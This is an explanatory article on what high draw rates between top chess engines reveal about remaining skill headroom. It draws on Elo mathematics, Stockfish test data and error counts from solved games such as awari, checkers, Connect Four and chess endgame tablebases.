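# What high draw rates imply about remaining skill headroom in games

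## What do draw rates, ratings and perfect play each measure?

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves by searching possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions. The best engines are far stronger than any human. The Stockfish project, which develops a leading open-source engine, puts the draw rate between top engines of similar strength at close to 100%, from the normal starting position or any opening that gives neither side much advantage. Longer thinking times and faster hardware raise the rate further.

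Correspondence players may use computers freely and think about a move for days or weeks (*Lengthy Correspondence*, The Spectator, 2022). They also draw around 98% of their games in many tournaments, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025). *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), written for the correspondence federation, records 126 draws in the 33rd world championship final, which ended in August 2025. The only ten wins followed the sudden death of one player.

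These figures could mean that chess players have little skill left to gain, or that they have plenty left to gain but it no longer shows in their results, much as a good student and a brilliant one both get full marks on an easy exam. To choose between these readings, we need to distinguish a player's results, rating and distance from perfect play, which move together among beginners but may not at the top of chess.

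### The value of a position

The game-theoretic value of a chess position is its result, a win, a draw or a loss, if both sides play without error from there. The rules fix the result of each final position, and the values of earlier positions can be worked out backwards from these. If White is to move and the value of every position White can move to is known, the position is a win for White if at least one move wins, a draw if no move wins but at least one draws, and a loss if every move loses. The same rule, with the colours exchanged, applies when Black is to move. Repeating this process would eventually give the value of the starting position.

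The procedure works only if every game must end. Chess meets this condition because a game is automatically drawn after 75 consecutive moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and captures and pawn moves eventually run out. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo studied chess in this way in 1913. *The fundamental theorem of finite games* (Hamkins, 2025) states the general result that in every finite two-player game without hidden information or chance moves, either one player has a winning strategy or both have drawing strategies, which guarantee at least a draw against anything the opponent tries.

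Under perfect play, the starting position in chess is a win, a draw or a loss for White, so its value cannot be a "slight advantage". White's familiar edge from moving first reflects how fallible players score. The position's value does depend on the rules, but *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) proves that it is the same with or without the rules that make repeated positions a draw. The proof does not extend to changing the limit on moves without a capture or pawn move.

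The decimal evaluation that an engine prints beside a position is a separate measure. On the Stockfish project's scale, 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning. The project fitted that scale to games in which Stockfish played itself with about a minute per side, so an evaluation forecasts results between players of that strength at that speed. Two positions with evaluations of 0.2 and 0.6 may well have the same game-theoretic value.

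A player's move can keep the value of a position or worsen it, but can't improve it, because the value already assumes the best available move. Perfect play, which game theorists also call minimax-optimal play, never worsens the value. A decisive error is a move that worsens it, for instance by turning a drawn position into a lost one. Many bad-looking moves are not decisive errors. For example, a player can give away a pawn in a drawn position and still have a draw.

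These definitions allow some simple bookkeeping. Count a win for White as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Each decisive error by White lowers the value by ½ or 1, and each one by Black raises it by ½ or 1, so at the end of the game

White's result = value of the start − total cost of White's errors + total cost of Black's errors.

If the starting position is a draw, the game ends in a draw exactly when the two players' error totals are equal. Both totals may be zero or both may be large, and the results table doesn't distinguish between these cases. Errors seem to have cancelled in the ninth game of the 2026 world championship match. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026), both players were in severe time trouble, and the champion, Gukesh D, was on the verge of losing when Javokhir Sindarov blundered on move 32. They agreed to a draw nine moves later.

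When one player makes a losing error and the opponent misses the win, the miss is also a decisive error, and the two errors cancel out. Two engines with the same blind spot could therefore keep drawing while both play imperfectly, and their games against each other would not reveal it.

### Is chess itself a draw?

A game is solved when people know the result of perfect play from the starting position and a method for achieving it. Checkers is the best-known large example. In chess, only endings have been solved. Databases called tablebases currently give this result for every position with up to seven pieces, including kings. The full game has about 10^44 positions, compared with about 5 × 10^20 for checkers.

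Strong players have long believed that chess is a draw. The Spectator quotes Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, as saying that all experts of his day conceded it. The change in match results since then is better evidence. In Steinitz's 1886 title match, 75% of the 20 games had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, fewer than 25% of the slow games did, which The Spectator attributes to modern players making far fewer mistakes. If White had a forced win that good players could find, White should win more often as skill rises, but draws have become more common instead. The correspondence games also suggest that chess is a draw. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) notes that 54% of the games in the 34th world final had finished by August 2026, all of them drawn.

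This is good evidence, but only about what present players and engines can find. The seven-piece tablebases contain forced mates more than 500 moves long, ignoring the fifty-move rule, and no engine plays them correctly without looking them up. If the starting position had a forced win like that, it would look like a draw to everybody. Nobody has even ruled out a forced win for Black, which could exist if having to move first were a disadvantage. Claude Shannon observed in 1950 that White could secure at least a draw if players were allowed to pass, but chess doesn't allow passing.

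As of early December 2026, there is no known proof that chess is a draw. Seven's theorem of September 2026 shows that the value of chess is the same under different repetition rules, but does not determine that value. Romano (2026), in *How to program a never-losing chess engine*, gives an algorithm that would find a never-losing strategy if one exists, but warns that it might not do so quickly. Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, reports that Musk wrote in September that chess "will be fully solved one day". A draw is therefore still an assumption, though a well-supported one, and several arguments about engines depend on it.

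### Tic-tac-toe, where the results run out early

Tic-tac-toe is known to be a draw with perfect play, and any first move keeps it one. The second move is the first that can lose. If X opens in a corner, every reply except the centre lets X force a win. In an afternoon, a child can learn the few rules that prevent such errors.

From then on the child cannot lose, and draws every game against a supercomputer or another child who knows the same rules. A tournament among such players would have a draw rate of 100%, so its results would not distinguish the seven-year-old from the supercomputer. None of these players has any decisive errors left to remove. We know this because the game has been solved. The draw rate alone would not show it, since the results would look the same if the players shared a blind spot.

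### What a rating measures

Most comparisons of chess players use Elo ratings, numbers whose difference between two players predicts their average score, with a draw counting as half a point. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With D = 0, the formula gives 0.5. With D = 60, the term 10^(−60/400) is about 0.708, so E is 1/1.708, or about 0.585. A player rated 60 points higher should score about 58.5 out of 100.

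In an example from the Stockfish project with exactly that score, one engine beats another with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which makes 19 + 39.5 = 58.5 points. The project calls this a convincing win that yields only a small Elo difference. It is convincing because, if each decisive game were a coin toss, the first engine would win at least 19 of the 21 only about once in 9,000 attempts. The 79 draws keep the rating gap small. A match can therefore give strong evidence that one engine is better even when the difference in rating is small.

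The formula uses only the difference D. Adding 1,000 points to every player on a list would leave its predictions unchanged, so a rating has meaning only relative to a pool of opponents and to the fixed point the list's compilers chose. Stockfish 15.1 was rated above 4,000 on some lists, but that figure cannot be compared with a human grandmaster's 2,800 because the two come from different pools. As the Stockfish project points out, a human would have to play the engine long enough to collect at least a handful of draws and wins to connect the pools, and the gap in strength makes this almost impossible.

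Match conditions matter as much as the pool. Playing time differs greatly between the self-play games behind Stockfish's evaluation scale, which last a couple of minutes, and ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final*, where players had 50 days for every ten moves. The choice of openings also matters. Testers often use unbalanced openings, which give one side a clear advantage, and have the engines play each one twice, with colours swapped (a game pair), so that neither engine benefits from the better side. Such openings produce fewer draws and larger Elo differences between the same two programs.

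An Elo rating measures how well a player scores against certain opponents under certain conditions. It contains no term for perfect play. Even a perfect player's rating would depend on the pool that player joined.

### Ceilings and headroom

The tic-tac-toe tournament has reached its outcome ceiling, the point at which the scoring leaves no room for better play to change results. A skill ceiling is the point at which play itself cannot be improved by a stated standard, such as making no decisive errors. The standard must be stated because a player can reach the ceiling by one standard and be well short of it by another.

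Correspondence chess shows how an outcome ceiling affects a competition. The 33rd final lasted more than two and a half years, and ten players shared the title. Each had drawn every game except the one against Aleksandr Dronov, which counted as a win because he died before it was finished. In effect, the championship went to whoever still had an unfinished game with him. The final standings don't show whether the ten played equally well.

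Changing the scoring also changes the outcome ceiling. In November 2025 Nickel announced a tournament to test, as a tiebreaker, a scoring system by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. An even draw gives each side 2 points, but some draws give 3 points to the side with more material and 1 to the other. This would separate players who tie under ordinary scoring. It also changes the game slightly, because losing a pawn in a dead-drawn ending can now lose a player points, so perfect play under the new scoring may not be perfect play under the old.

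Headroom is the distance left to a ceiling, and it has four senses here.

| Headroom in | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Results | How far a player's score in a given competition can still rise | Against an opponent who never errs, a player draws 96 games and loses 4, for 48 points out of 100. If the game is a draw, perfect play would bring 50. |
| Errors | How many decisive errors the player still makes, punished or not | A player draws ten games but stood lost in three of them, and the opponent missed the win each time. The score hides at least three errors. |
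| Points won from a given opponent | The gap between the player's score against one particular opponent and the highest score anyone could make | A child never blocks diagonals at tic-tac-toe. An adult who plays safely but ignores diagonals draws games that were there to be won. |
| Computing cost | How much less calculation could produce equally good play | Two engines choose the same moves, one in a minute and the other in a second. The slower one could be at least sixty times cheaper. |

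The best response to a particular opponent is the play that scores most against them, given the mistakes they make. It need not be perfect play, since a risky move can be the right choice against someone who will answer it badly. Testers can use time odds to compare how much computation engines need, giving one engine several times more thinking time and looking for the factor at which the two score equally. Odds games, in which the stronger side starts with a handicap such as a missing piece, give evidence of how many points a player can win from a weaker opponent.

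Engines of similar strength playing from balanced openings have almost no headroom left in their results. We can't infer from this how much of the other three kinds of headroom remains. Two engines can draw every game against each other even if one needs only a tenth of the other's time, or would score far more points against a grandmaster who starts with an extra knight.

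## How can one engine be much better than another if nearly all their games are drawn?

An engine that starts from a drawn position can win only if its opponent makes a decisive error. In most balanced positions several moves keep the draw, so the opponent can play the fourth-best of them and still be drawing.

Inferior moves tend to lead to positions where fewer moves hold the draw, so the next mistake is more likely to lose the game. But a strong engine usually finds one of those moves, and then the result doesn't show that its opponent played better.

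### How much Elo a rare mistake costs

Suppose that chess is a draw, and that a perfect player meets an opponent who makes a losing mistake in a fraction p of their games. The perfect player wins those games and draws the others, for an average score of

E = p × 1 + (1 − p) × ½ = (1 + p)/2.

The opponent averages (1 − p)/2. Under the Elo formula the rating gap depends only on the ratio of the two scores:

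Elo gap = 400 · log10((1 + p)/(1 − p)).

| Games with a losing mistake (p) | Perfect player's score in 100 games | Elo gap | Frequency of losing mistakes, if games last 60 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5 | 3.5 | one in about 6,000 moves |
| 10% | 55 | 35 | one in about 570 moves |
| 25% | 62.5 | 89 | one in about 210 moves |
| 50% | 75 | 191 | one in about 87 moves |

When p, the share of games a player loses to the perfect player, is small, each percentage point lowers the player's rating by about 3.5 Elo. A player who cuts p from 50% to 25% gains 102 Elo against the perfect player, while one who cuts it from 1% to 0.5% gains less than 2, although both halve their losses. So two engines near the top can have nearly the same rating even if one errs several times as often as the other.

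The model takes p as given, but a player's p depends on the openings, the time available and the opponent. Even among perfect players, one who trades into simple endings will see fewer mistakes from opponents than one who keeps the position complicated.

### Mistakes that equals do not punish

We can't infer p from the draw rate between two equal engines either. Suppose each engine makes a losing mistake in a fraction p of games, and its opponent exploits the mistake with probability r. For small p, the share of games with a winner is then about 2pr. If 2% of games have a winner, pr is 1%. The engines could be making losing mistakes in 1% of games and always being punished, or making them in 20% of games and being punished one time in 20. Closely related programs tend to share blind spots, so they are especially likely to miss each other's mistakes.

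A stronger opponent would punish more of an engine's mistakes, and it could steer towards positions where the engine is more likely to make them.

People nevertheless infer a lot from runs of draws. In a November 2025 forum thread, *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Uski described two 100-game matches between Stockfish 17.1 and a newer development version, without prepared openings. The engines drew 98% of the games with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move (written 60+0.6), and all 100 games with twice as much time. Uski concluded, perhaps jokingly, that chess was solved.

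At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 draws in a row rule out only the possibility that more than roughly 3% of games between these engines would have a winner in the long run. If the rate were 3%, a match of 100 games would still be all draws about one time in 21. If one engine won all of the decisive games at that rate, it would be about 10 Elo stronger, which is a respectable gain for a new version. The difference between 98% and 100% draws doesn't mean much either, because if 2% of games had a winner in the long run, a 100-game match would still have none about 13% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take around 3,000 consecutive draws. The Stockfish project recommends tens of thousands of games for measuring differences at this level.

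Smaller matches leave room for even larger differences in strength. In *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns*, Schröder relayed a test in which Stockfish 14 played itself, with one side given 5 minutes plus 5 seconds per move and the other 12 times as much. All 12 games were draws. By the same calculation, this result is compatible with the side with more time winning a fifth of its games and being more than 70 Elo better.

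More games would narrow these limits, but only on the product pr.

### Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14

A better way to find an engine's mistakes is to give it a stronger opponent. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's test results, includes a match between version 17 and version 14, its leading release in 2021. The engines played 35,840 game pairs from balanced openings and as many from unbalanced ones, with 60 seconds each per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. The project then repeated the match with more time for version 14.

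| Time for version 14 | Openings | Pairs won by 17 | Pairs tied | Pairs lost by 17 | Elo gap | Game-pair Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Balanced | 13,475 | 22,234 | 131 | 72 | 205 |
| Equal | Unbalanced | 30,376 | 5,269 | 195 | 164 | 221 |
| 4 times | Balanced | 4,314 | 31,090 | 436 | 19 | 100 |
| 4 times | Unbalanced | 19,660 | 14,134 | 2,046 | 88 | 98 |
| 8 times | Balanced | 2,169 | 32,949 | 722 | 7 | 48 |
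| 8 times | Unbalanced | 13,822 | 17,703 | 4,315 | 46 | 50 |

With equal time and balanced openings, version 17 won 103 game pairs against version 14 for every one it lost. Its lead was only 72 Elo because 62% of the pairs were tied. Version 14 lost more than a third of the pairs, and no one could have told from its draws against the engines of 2021 how often a later program would beat it.

The clearest example is in the rows where version 17's opponent had eight times more thinking time. From balanced openings, the engines tied 92% of their pairs, and the Elo gap was 7, which looks negligible. Yet version 17 won three times as many pairs as it lost (2,169 to 722), a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

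### Counting pairs instead of points

The ordinary Elo gap more than doubles when the openings change from balanced to unbalanced, while the last column of the table barely moves. The Stockfish project calls the measure in that column normalized game pair Elo. It is

100 · log10((2 × pairs won 2–0 + pairs won 1½–½) / (2 × pairs lost 0–2 + pairs lost ½–1½)).

With balanced openings and equal time, version 17 won 1,196 game pairs by 2–0 and 12,279 by 1½–½, and lost 131 by ½–1½. The formula leaves out tied pairs and counts each 2–0 win twice, so the fraction is 14,671/131, or about 112, and 100 times its base-10 logarithm is 205.

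In an unbalanced opening, the side with the advantage, normally White, often wins. Pohl (2026), an independent tester, ran 27,000 long games from such openings, and White won 36.5% of them and Black 0.1%. If each engine wins its game as White, the pair of games is tied. The better engine typically wins a pair by beating its opponent as White and holding a draw as Black.

Suppose that over a pair of games, the stronger engine gives away half a point with probability a and the weaker one with probability b. An opening close to the line between a win and a draw makes smaller mistakes matter, which multiplies both probabilities by a factor k. The score difference is proportional to k(b − a), so it grows with k. The ratio kb/ka equals b/a, so it doesn't depend on k.

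In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, chess programmer H. G. Muller argued for starting games from positions on the brink of a win, where even a slightly better performance should immediately change the score.

The cancellation is only approximate, because unbalanced openings don't necessarily multiply both engines' mistakes by the same factor. In faster games, played at 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move, the game-pair figures were 155 from balanced openings and 185 from unbalanced ones. When version 14 had six times more time at that speed, it led by 5 Elo from balanced openings but trailed by 7 from unbalanced ones.

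Another way to count pairs is to treat each one as a single game. NCM (2025), a site that tests development versions of Stockfish, reported 20,000 games from unbalanced openings between a newer version and Stockfish 15. The newer version led by 106 Elo when scored on points and by 232 Elo when the same games were scored on pairs.

Muller argued in *Elo points gain from doubling time* that a small Elo gap is very misleading when most games are drawn. An engine with 9.9% wins, 90% draws and 0.1% losses scores 54.9%, the same as one with 10.9% wins, 88% draws and 1.1% losses. Both lead their opponents by 34 Elo, but the first wins 99 games per loss and the second about 10. Another programmer, Don, replied that an engine that scores only 55% should have a rating that reflects it, however superior it may be in some other sense. Don is right if the aim is to predict tournament scores. The win-loss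 ratio is better for comparing how often two engines make mistakes, although, like Elo, it reflects only the mistakes that the opponent punished.

### What a sixteenfold time advantage means

The project also compares engines by time odds, which avoids choosing between Elo definitions because an equal score means equal strength under all of them. It estimates that version 14 would need about 6 times as much thinking time as version 17 to score equally in the fast games, and about 16 times as much in the slower ones.

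The figure of 16 extrapolates one doubling beyond the test, where the largest time advantage was eightfold and version 17 was still ahead. When its opponent's advantage rose from fourfold to eightfold, version 17's lead fell by about 50 points of game-pair Elo, leaving about 50. If the trend continues, one more doubling should roughly erase the lead.

It would be natural to conclude that version 17 is further ahead in slower games. But the factor could also grow because extra time does less for version 14. If each doubling of its time is worth about the same number of points, then

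equivalent time odds = 2^(gap at equal time / points gained per doubling).

An engine that gained almost nothing from thinking longer would need many times more thinking time to make up even a trivial deficit. Needing that much more time to match another engine could therefore mean that extra time barely helps or that the other engine is much better.

The project's counts suggest that each explanation accounts for roughly half of the factor's growth. From balanced openings, the game-pair gap at equal time rose from 155 in the fast games to 205 in the slower ones, while the average gain to version 14 from doubling its time fell from about 64 points to 52. The larger gap alone would have raised the factor from about 5 to 9, and the smaller gain from extra time raised it further, to about 15. The split is similar for unbalanced openings.

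So version 17 uses its computing time much better than version 14, which had a lot of room to become more efficient. But it doesn't follow that version 17 makes one sixteenth as many mistakes.

### Diminishing returns to thinking time

Engine testers have long discussed the shrinking value of extra time. In October 2021, the chess programmer Ed Schröder published measurements on rebel13.nl in which each engine played a copy of itself that had twice as much time. Stockfish 14 gained 38 Elo from doubling its time from one second per move to two. The next three doublings, up to 16 seconds, added 35, 15 and 24 Elo, while the draw rate rose from 84% to 89%.

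Schröder had found larger gains for an older program, Stockfish 9 from 2018. In tests described in rebel13.nl's *Experiments*, a doubling added 109 Elo at 15 seconds per 40 moves and about 45 at 20 minutes per 40 moves, though the slower match had only 100 games.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and developer of the rival engine Komodo, wrote in *Stockfish and Dragon time odds matches* (2021) that with 85% draws, the Elo gains would be small even if the ratio of wins to losses was huge. He was objecting, while Schröder's later matches were still in progress, to reading these numbers as a sign that top engines are running out of improvements to find.

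We can check this using Schröder's own scores and draw rates. The table shows how much four engines gained when given two seconds per move instead of one, with the ratio of wins to losses calculated from the scores.

| Engine | Draws | Elo gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 39% | 121 | 3.6 |
| Stockfish 11 | 65% | 88 | 6.1 |
| Dragon 2.5 | 76% | 52 | 4.1 |
| Stockfish 14 | 84% | 38 | 5.2 |

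Fruit, by far the weakest of the four engines, gained three times as much Elo as Stockfish 14, but Stockfish 14 won more games per loss. The win-to-loss ratios are rough because the top engines lost few games, but they don't show the steep fall seen in the Elo column.

In the error model, suppose that every doubling of time halves an engine's losing mistakes and that opponents punish all of them. If two copies of the engine play each other and one has twice as much time, that copy always wins two games for each one it loses. But each further doubling halves the number of games with a winner, so the Elo gain halves too. Extra time keeps removing the same proportion of mistakes, even when the Elo gain becomes so small that extra time seems to have almost stopped helping.

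In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair limited the engine Gaviota by the number of positions it could search per move. Doubling that number was worth 194 Elo at 2,000 positions and 124 at 128,000. When Hair left out the draws, the gain fell only from 265 to 245, so most of the apparent decline came from draws.

Gaps between different engines also shrink when the engines have more time. In *NNUE at LTC*, Drost cited a rating list on which Stockfish 11 led the engine Ethereal by 253 Elo in one-minute games and by 170 in one-hour games. Drost attributed this to Ethereal being less likely to blunder away a draw when it has more time, not to it using the time better than Stockfish does.

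Draws only partly explain why extra search gains less Elo as engines search deeper, though. In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Kai Laskos assumed that the engine Houdini's ratio of wins to losses would stay constant as games got longer, but found that it fell. The Stockfish project's data also show smaller gains at greater search depth, which is the nominal number of half-moves an engine looks ahead. Searching to depth 9 rather than 8 gained 186 Elo, while searching to 18 rather than 17 gained 52. The gain still fell from 289 to 105 in normalized Elo, which allows for some of the effect of draws by dividing an engine's advantage by the scatter of the results.

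Doubling an engine's thinking time should gain less Elo at longer time controls if deeper searches change its chosen move less often. A contributor to *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* argued that an engine has fewer chances per minute to switch moves as its search goes on, which limits the gain from extra time. In a curve from the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, the gain falls to 7 Elo when the time per side doubles from about 11 hours to 23.

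The evidence is mixed on whether newer engines gain less from extra time than older ones. In one set of the project's tests, a 20% time advantage was worth between 28 and 39 Elo for every version from 5 to 17.1, with no steady decline. Close to half the games were drawn for every version, so draws could not compress the later results more than the earlier ones. But in a separate tournament of five-second games from unbalanced openings, the value of the same advantage fell from 38 Elo for version 7 to about 25 for version 15.

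Some testers would leave draws out of ratings. In a thread opened by Blass, *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* (2021), Kaufman said that under such ratings, gains don't shrink with longer games and may even grow. Schröder recalculated a rating list this way, which put Stockfish 13 about 450 points above Stockfish 11. But long games on fast hardware produce few decisive results. As a substitute, Kaufman suggested playing from openings near the line between a win and a draw, rating the games normally and doubling the gain.

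### The gains of 2026

The Stockfish project reported that version 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo over version 17 and won four game pairs for each one it lost. Part of that gain came with version 17.1, which the project had put at up to 20 Elo above version 17. The project reported that version 19, released in September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo over version 18 and won more than three times as many pairs as it lost.

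*Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Uski, 2025) gives an example of the kind of match behind such figures, taken from the project's testing. A late development version of Stockfish 18 played version 17 with eight processor threads per engine, at 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. The newer version led by 42 Elo after 4,902 games, with 773 game pairs won, 183 lost and 1,495 tied. Only 47% of the games were draws, which suggests that the openings were unbalanced. About three weeks earlier, Uski ran a match between similar versions from the normal starting position, and all 100 games were drawn.

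The testing setup may have contributed too. In the same thread, Pohl attributed part of the improvement to a change that makes Stockfish run faster when many single-threaded copies share one machine, as in large tests. Uski answered that the change had gained nothing in NCM's tests, and Pohl replied that NCM runs the engine on eight threads rather than one. Pohl credited the rest of the improvement to a new neural network that takes account of which pieces are under threat.

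Pohl's own matches are much slower, at 30 minutes per side plus 5 seconds per move, and use one thread and unbalanced openings. In results from November 2026, version 18 scored 45.8% against version 19 in 3,000 games, and version 17 scored 41.6% against version 19. Pohl's rating list puts version 19 about 30 points above version 18, and version 18 about 29 above version 17. The gains are still clear in long games but smaller than the project's headline figures. About 64% of Pohl's games were draws, even though the openings gave White a large advantage.

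## How close to perfect were champions in games where perfect play is known?

Losses to a stronger engine can reveal some of an engine's mistakes. In a solved game, researchers can find all of them by comparing each move with perfect play, including mistakes the opponent didn't punish.

Researchers can grade every move of an old game only with a strong solution, which gives the value of every position that can arise. A weak solution only has to cover play from the starting position, and players who make mistakes soon leave the lines it covers.

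### Awari

Awari is an African board game in which two players take turns sowing stones around twelve pits. A player who captures more than 24 of the 48 stones wins. *Awari is Solved* (Romein and Bal, 2002) reported a strong solution, which showed that the game is a draw with perfect play. Romein and Bal used 144 processors for 51 hours to work backwards from the final positions and find the exact outcome of about 889 billion positions.

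That did not surprise people who knew the game, but the quality of earlier play did. Romein and Bal looked back at eight games between Marvin and Softwari, two programs of world-champion level, at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Five were draws, and Marvin won the match 4½–3½. People had expected almost perfect play. Both programs had databases for every position with up to 34 stones, and each game stopped when it reached that number, so the recorded moves come from the harder part of the game.

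Romein and Bal called a move wrong if it led to fewer captures than possible. By that standard, Marvin chose correctly 82% of the time and Softwari 87%. A wrong move is not always decisive, since a player can waste a stone and still be winning. The annotated game scores give the exact value after each wrong move, so a reader can count both the wrong moves and the decisive ones.

| Game | Result | Moves by both players | Wrong moves | Moves that changed win, draw or loss |
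|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marvin won | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Softwari won | 84 | 14 | 5 |
| 3 | Draw | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Draw | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Draw | 33 | 9 | 7 |
| 6 | Draw | 41 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | Draw | 51 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | Marvin won | 89 | 25 | 7 |

The programs made 30 decisive errors in 388 moves, a rate of 7.7%, or nearly four per game. Two of the five draws were flawless, and the other three contained 13 decisive errors that cancelled out. In game 5, Marvin's position went from losing to level, winning, level, losing, winning and back to level, and Marvin scored the same half point as in game 3.

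Expert commentators missed much of this. The original annotators wrote that after a mistake on move 6 of game 8, Softwari was at least two stones down for the rest of the game, but according to the database, it drew level three times. Some errors came from the programs' opening books, as early as the third move. Experts had also thought that only one reply to the usual first move avoided a loss, but at least three do.

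Romein and Bal estimated that either program would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21. By that estimate, two programs that drew most of their games with each other would typically have lost to a perfect player. Their eight games show that programs with near-perfect reputations can draw often and still make frequent decisive errors, but games from 2000 don't show how well modern engines play.

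### Checkers

Top-level checkers produced even more draws. A team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta started work on the program Chinook in 1989. In 1992 Chinook lost a title match to the world champion, Marion Tinsley, by four wins to two with 33 draws. The 1994 rematch opened with six draws before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. In 1995 Chinook beat Don Lafferty with one win and 31 draws. The three matches produced 70 draws in 77 games, or 91%.

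Twelve years later, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw. They worked backwards to compute the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forwards from the start for lines of play that reach those positions. Proving that one side can hold a draw requires only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so the search examined only about 10^14 of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions.

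Grandmasters had conjectured for decades that checkers is a draw with perfect play, and they were right. Experts were also right about the result of perfect play in awari. This slightly supports the belief that chess is a draw too. In 2023, Hiroki Takizawa announced a computation showing that Othello is also a draw.

We can infer much less from the proof about how well Tinsley, Lafferty and Chinook played. Each of the seven games with a winner must contain a decisive error if it began from a drawn position. Whether each did needs checking, because tournament players usually start from three randomly chosen moves, and the proof had to settle only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings. The 70 draws may have been flawless, like awari games 3 and 4, or full of errors that cancelled out, like awari game 5. Nobody seems to have published a move-by-move count of the errors.

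The 2007 solution doesn't make such a count easy, because it is a weak solution. It shows how to hold the draw, but it may not show how to win after an opponent's losing mistake. Only the late stages of the match games, with ten pieces or fewer, could be looked up directly.

Checkers offers some indirect evidence. Tinsley lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, though this record leaves out any errors that went unpunished. When people compared the proof's main lines with published human analysis by hand, they found only unimportant errors, all in the human analysis. Mistakes away from the main lines could go uncorrected for decades. Grayson (2007) describes a position that checkers masters had considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second.

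### Superhuman and perfect play in Connect Four and Chomp

Programs that learn by playing themselves give another way to study the gap to perfect play. The best-known is AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained to superhuman strength at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to choose a better move. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the results of the games.

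In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained small AlphaZero-style agents on two games for which they had exact solvers. They define superhuman play as performance above human level or above strong existing programs, and perfect play as choosing an optimal move from every legal position.

In Connect Four, the first player wins with perfect play by starting in the centre column. Kong and colleagues had their basic agent play 60 games against itself. It matched the solver on 78.5% of moves but never for a whole game, and its first miss usually came on the first or second move of the game.

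The solver also scores speed, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary counts as a miss. In one annotated game, eight of the 39 moves differed from the solver's choice, and five of those changed the game-theoretic value, a decisive-error rate of 13% of all moves. The first move turned a won position into a lost one, but the first player still won because each side lost 1½ points through errors, which cancelled out.

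Chomp is played on a rectangular grid. A move removes a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses. There are no draws, and the first player can always win on the boards in the study. On a square board, the first player can win easily by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves two arms of equal length, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The agent made no errors in one annotated game on each of two square boards.

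On boards of 9×10 and 10×11, where no such trick works, the agent gave away the win on its first move in all 60 games on each board. Players in winning positions gave away the win on 39% of their moves on the smaller board and 53% on the larger. These mistakes made up 24% and 36% of all moves, including moves from positions that were already lost.

An agent can win often and still fail a test like this because winning a game only requires making fewer costly mistakes than the opponent, while the exact test counts every mistake. Training by self-play can also preserve mistakes. If an agent makes a losing move and its copy fails to punish it, the agent may still win, and the network then learns that the position was good. This happened in the experiment, where the player to move went on to win from 117 of 814 Connect Four positions that were lost against perfect play.

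To test whether a better training signal would help, Kong and colleagues added the solver's preferred moves to the training. The agreement rate in Connect Four rose to 85%, but the agent still played no perfect games. In 10×11 Chomp, the new agent played all 60 games perfectly from the starting position. But it chose correctly in only 29 of 35 winning positions reached by random moves on the same board, so an opponent who left its usual lines could have found its mistakes.

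These agents have not been shown to be superhuman. Each learned from only 7,000 self-play games in Chomp or 14,000 in Connect Four, and Kong and colleagues report no results against people or other programs. A much larger training run might remove most of these errors. Still, the experiment shows how self-play can leave serious errors in place, and why an agent's wins against a copy of itself are weak evidence that those errors are gone.

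### Engines in chess endings

Tablebases strongly solve a small part of chess, so they allow the same exact test. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) used them to grade Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. In the non-trivial three- and four-piece endings, they tested every position where a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it did change the result, so a slow win was still correct.

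They compared two networks. One came from very early in training and the other was the strongest of its generation by May 2021. Each chose moves first without any search and then with a search of 400 simulations, a small number by the standards of serious play. Adding up their counts for the four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions in all, gives these error rates:

| Network | Without search | With 400 simulations |
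|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made 714 mistakes, or one in about 29,000 positions. In the three-piece endings it made none.

The remaining mistakes were unevenly spread. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of the tested positions were draws, and the strong network without search erred in 2% of these, against 0.15% of the won positions. Haque and colleagues found that the network also tended to err more at depths with fewer positions. In the same ending, a 400-simulation search corrected all the mistakes that lose quickly and left only some whose consequences lay many moves ahead.

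More search usually helped, though sometimes slowly. In one position, two king moves won and a third only drew. Leela's network ranked the drawing move first, and the search kept selecting it until about 12,000 simulations.

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the test to Stockfish 15.1 and some five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Testing without search is especially harsh on Stockfish, because its small network is meant to evaluate positions at the end of a long search. Both engines made far fewer mistakes in the four-piece endings where they could search 400 positions.

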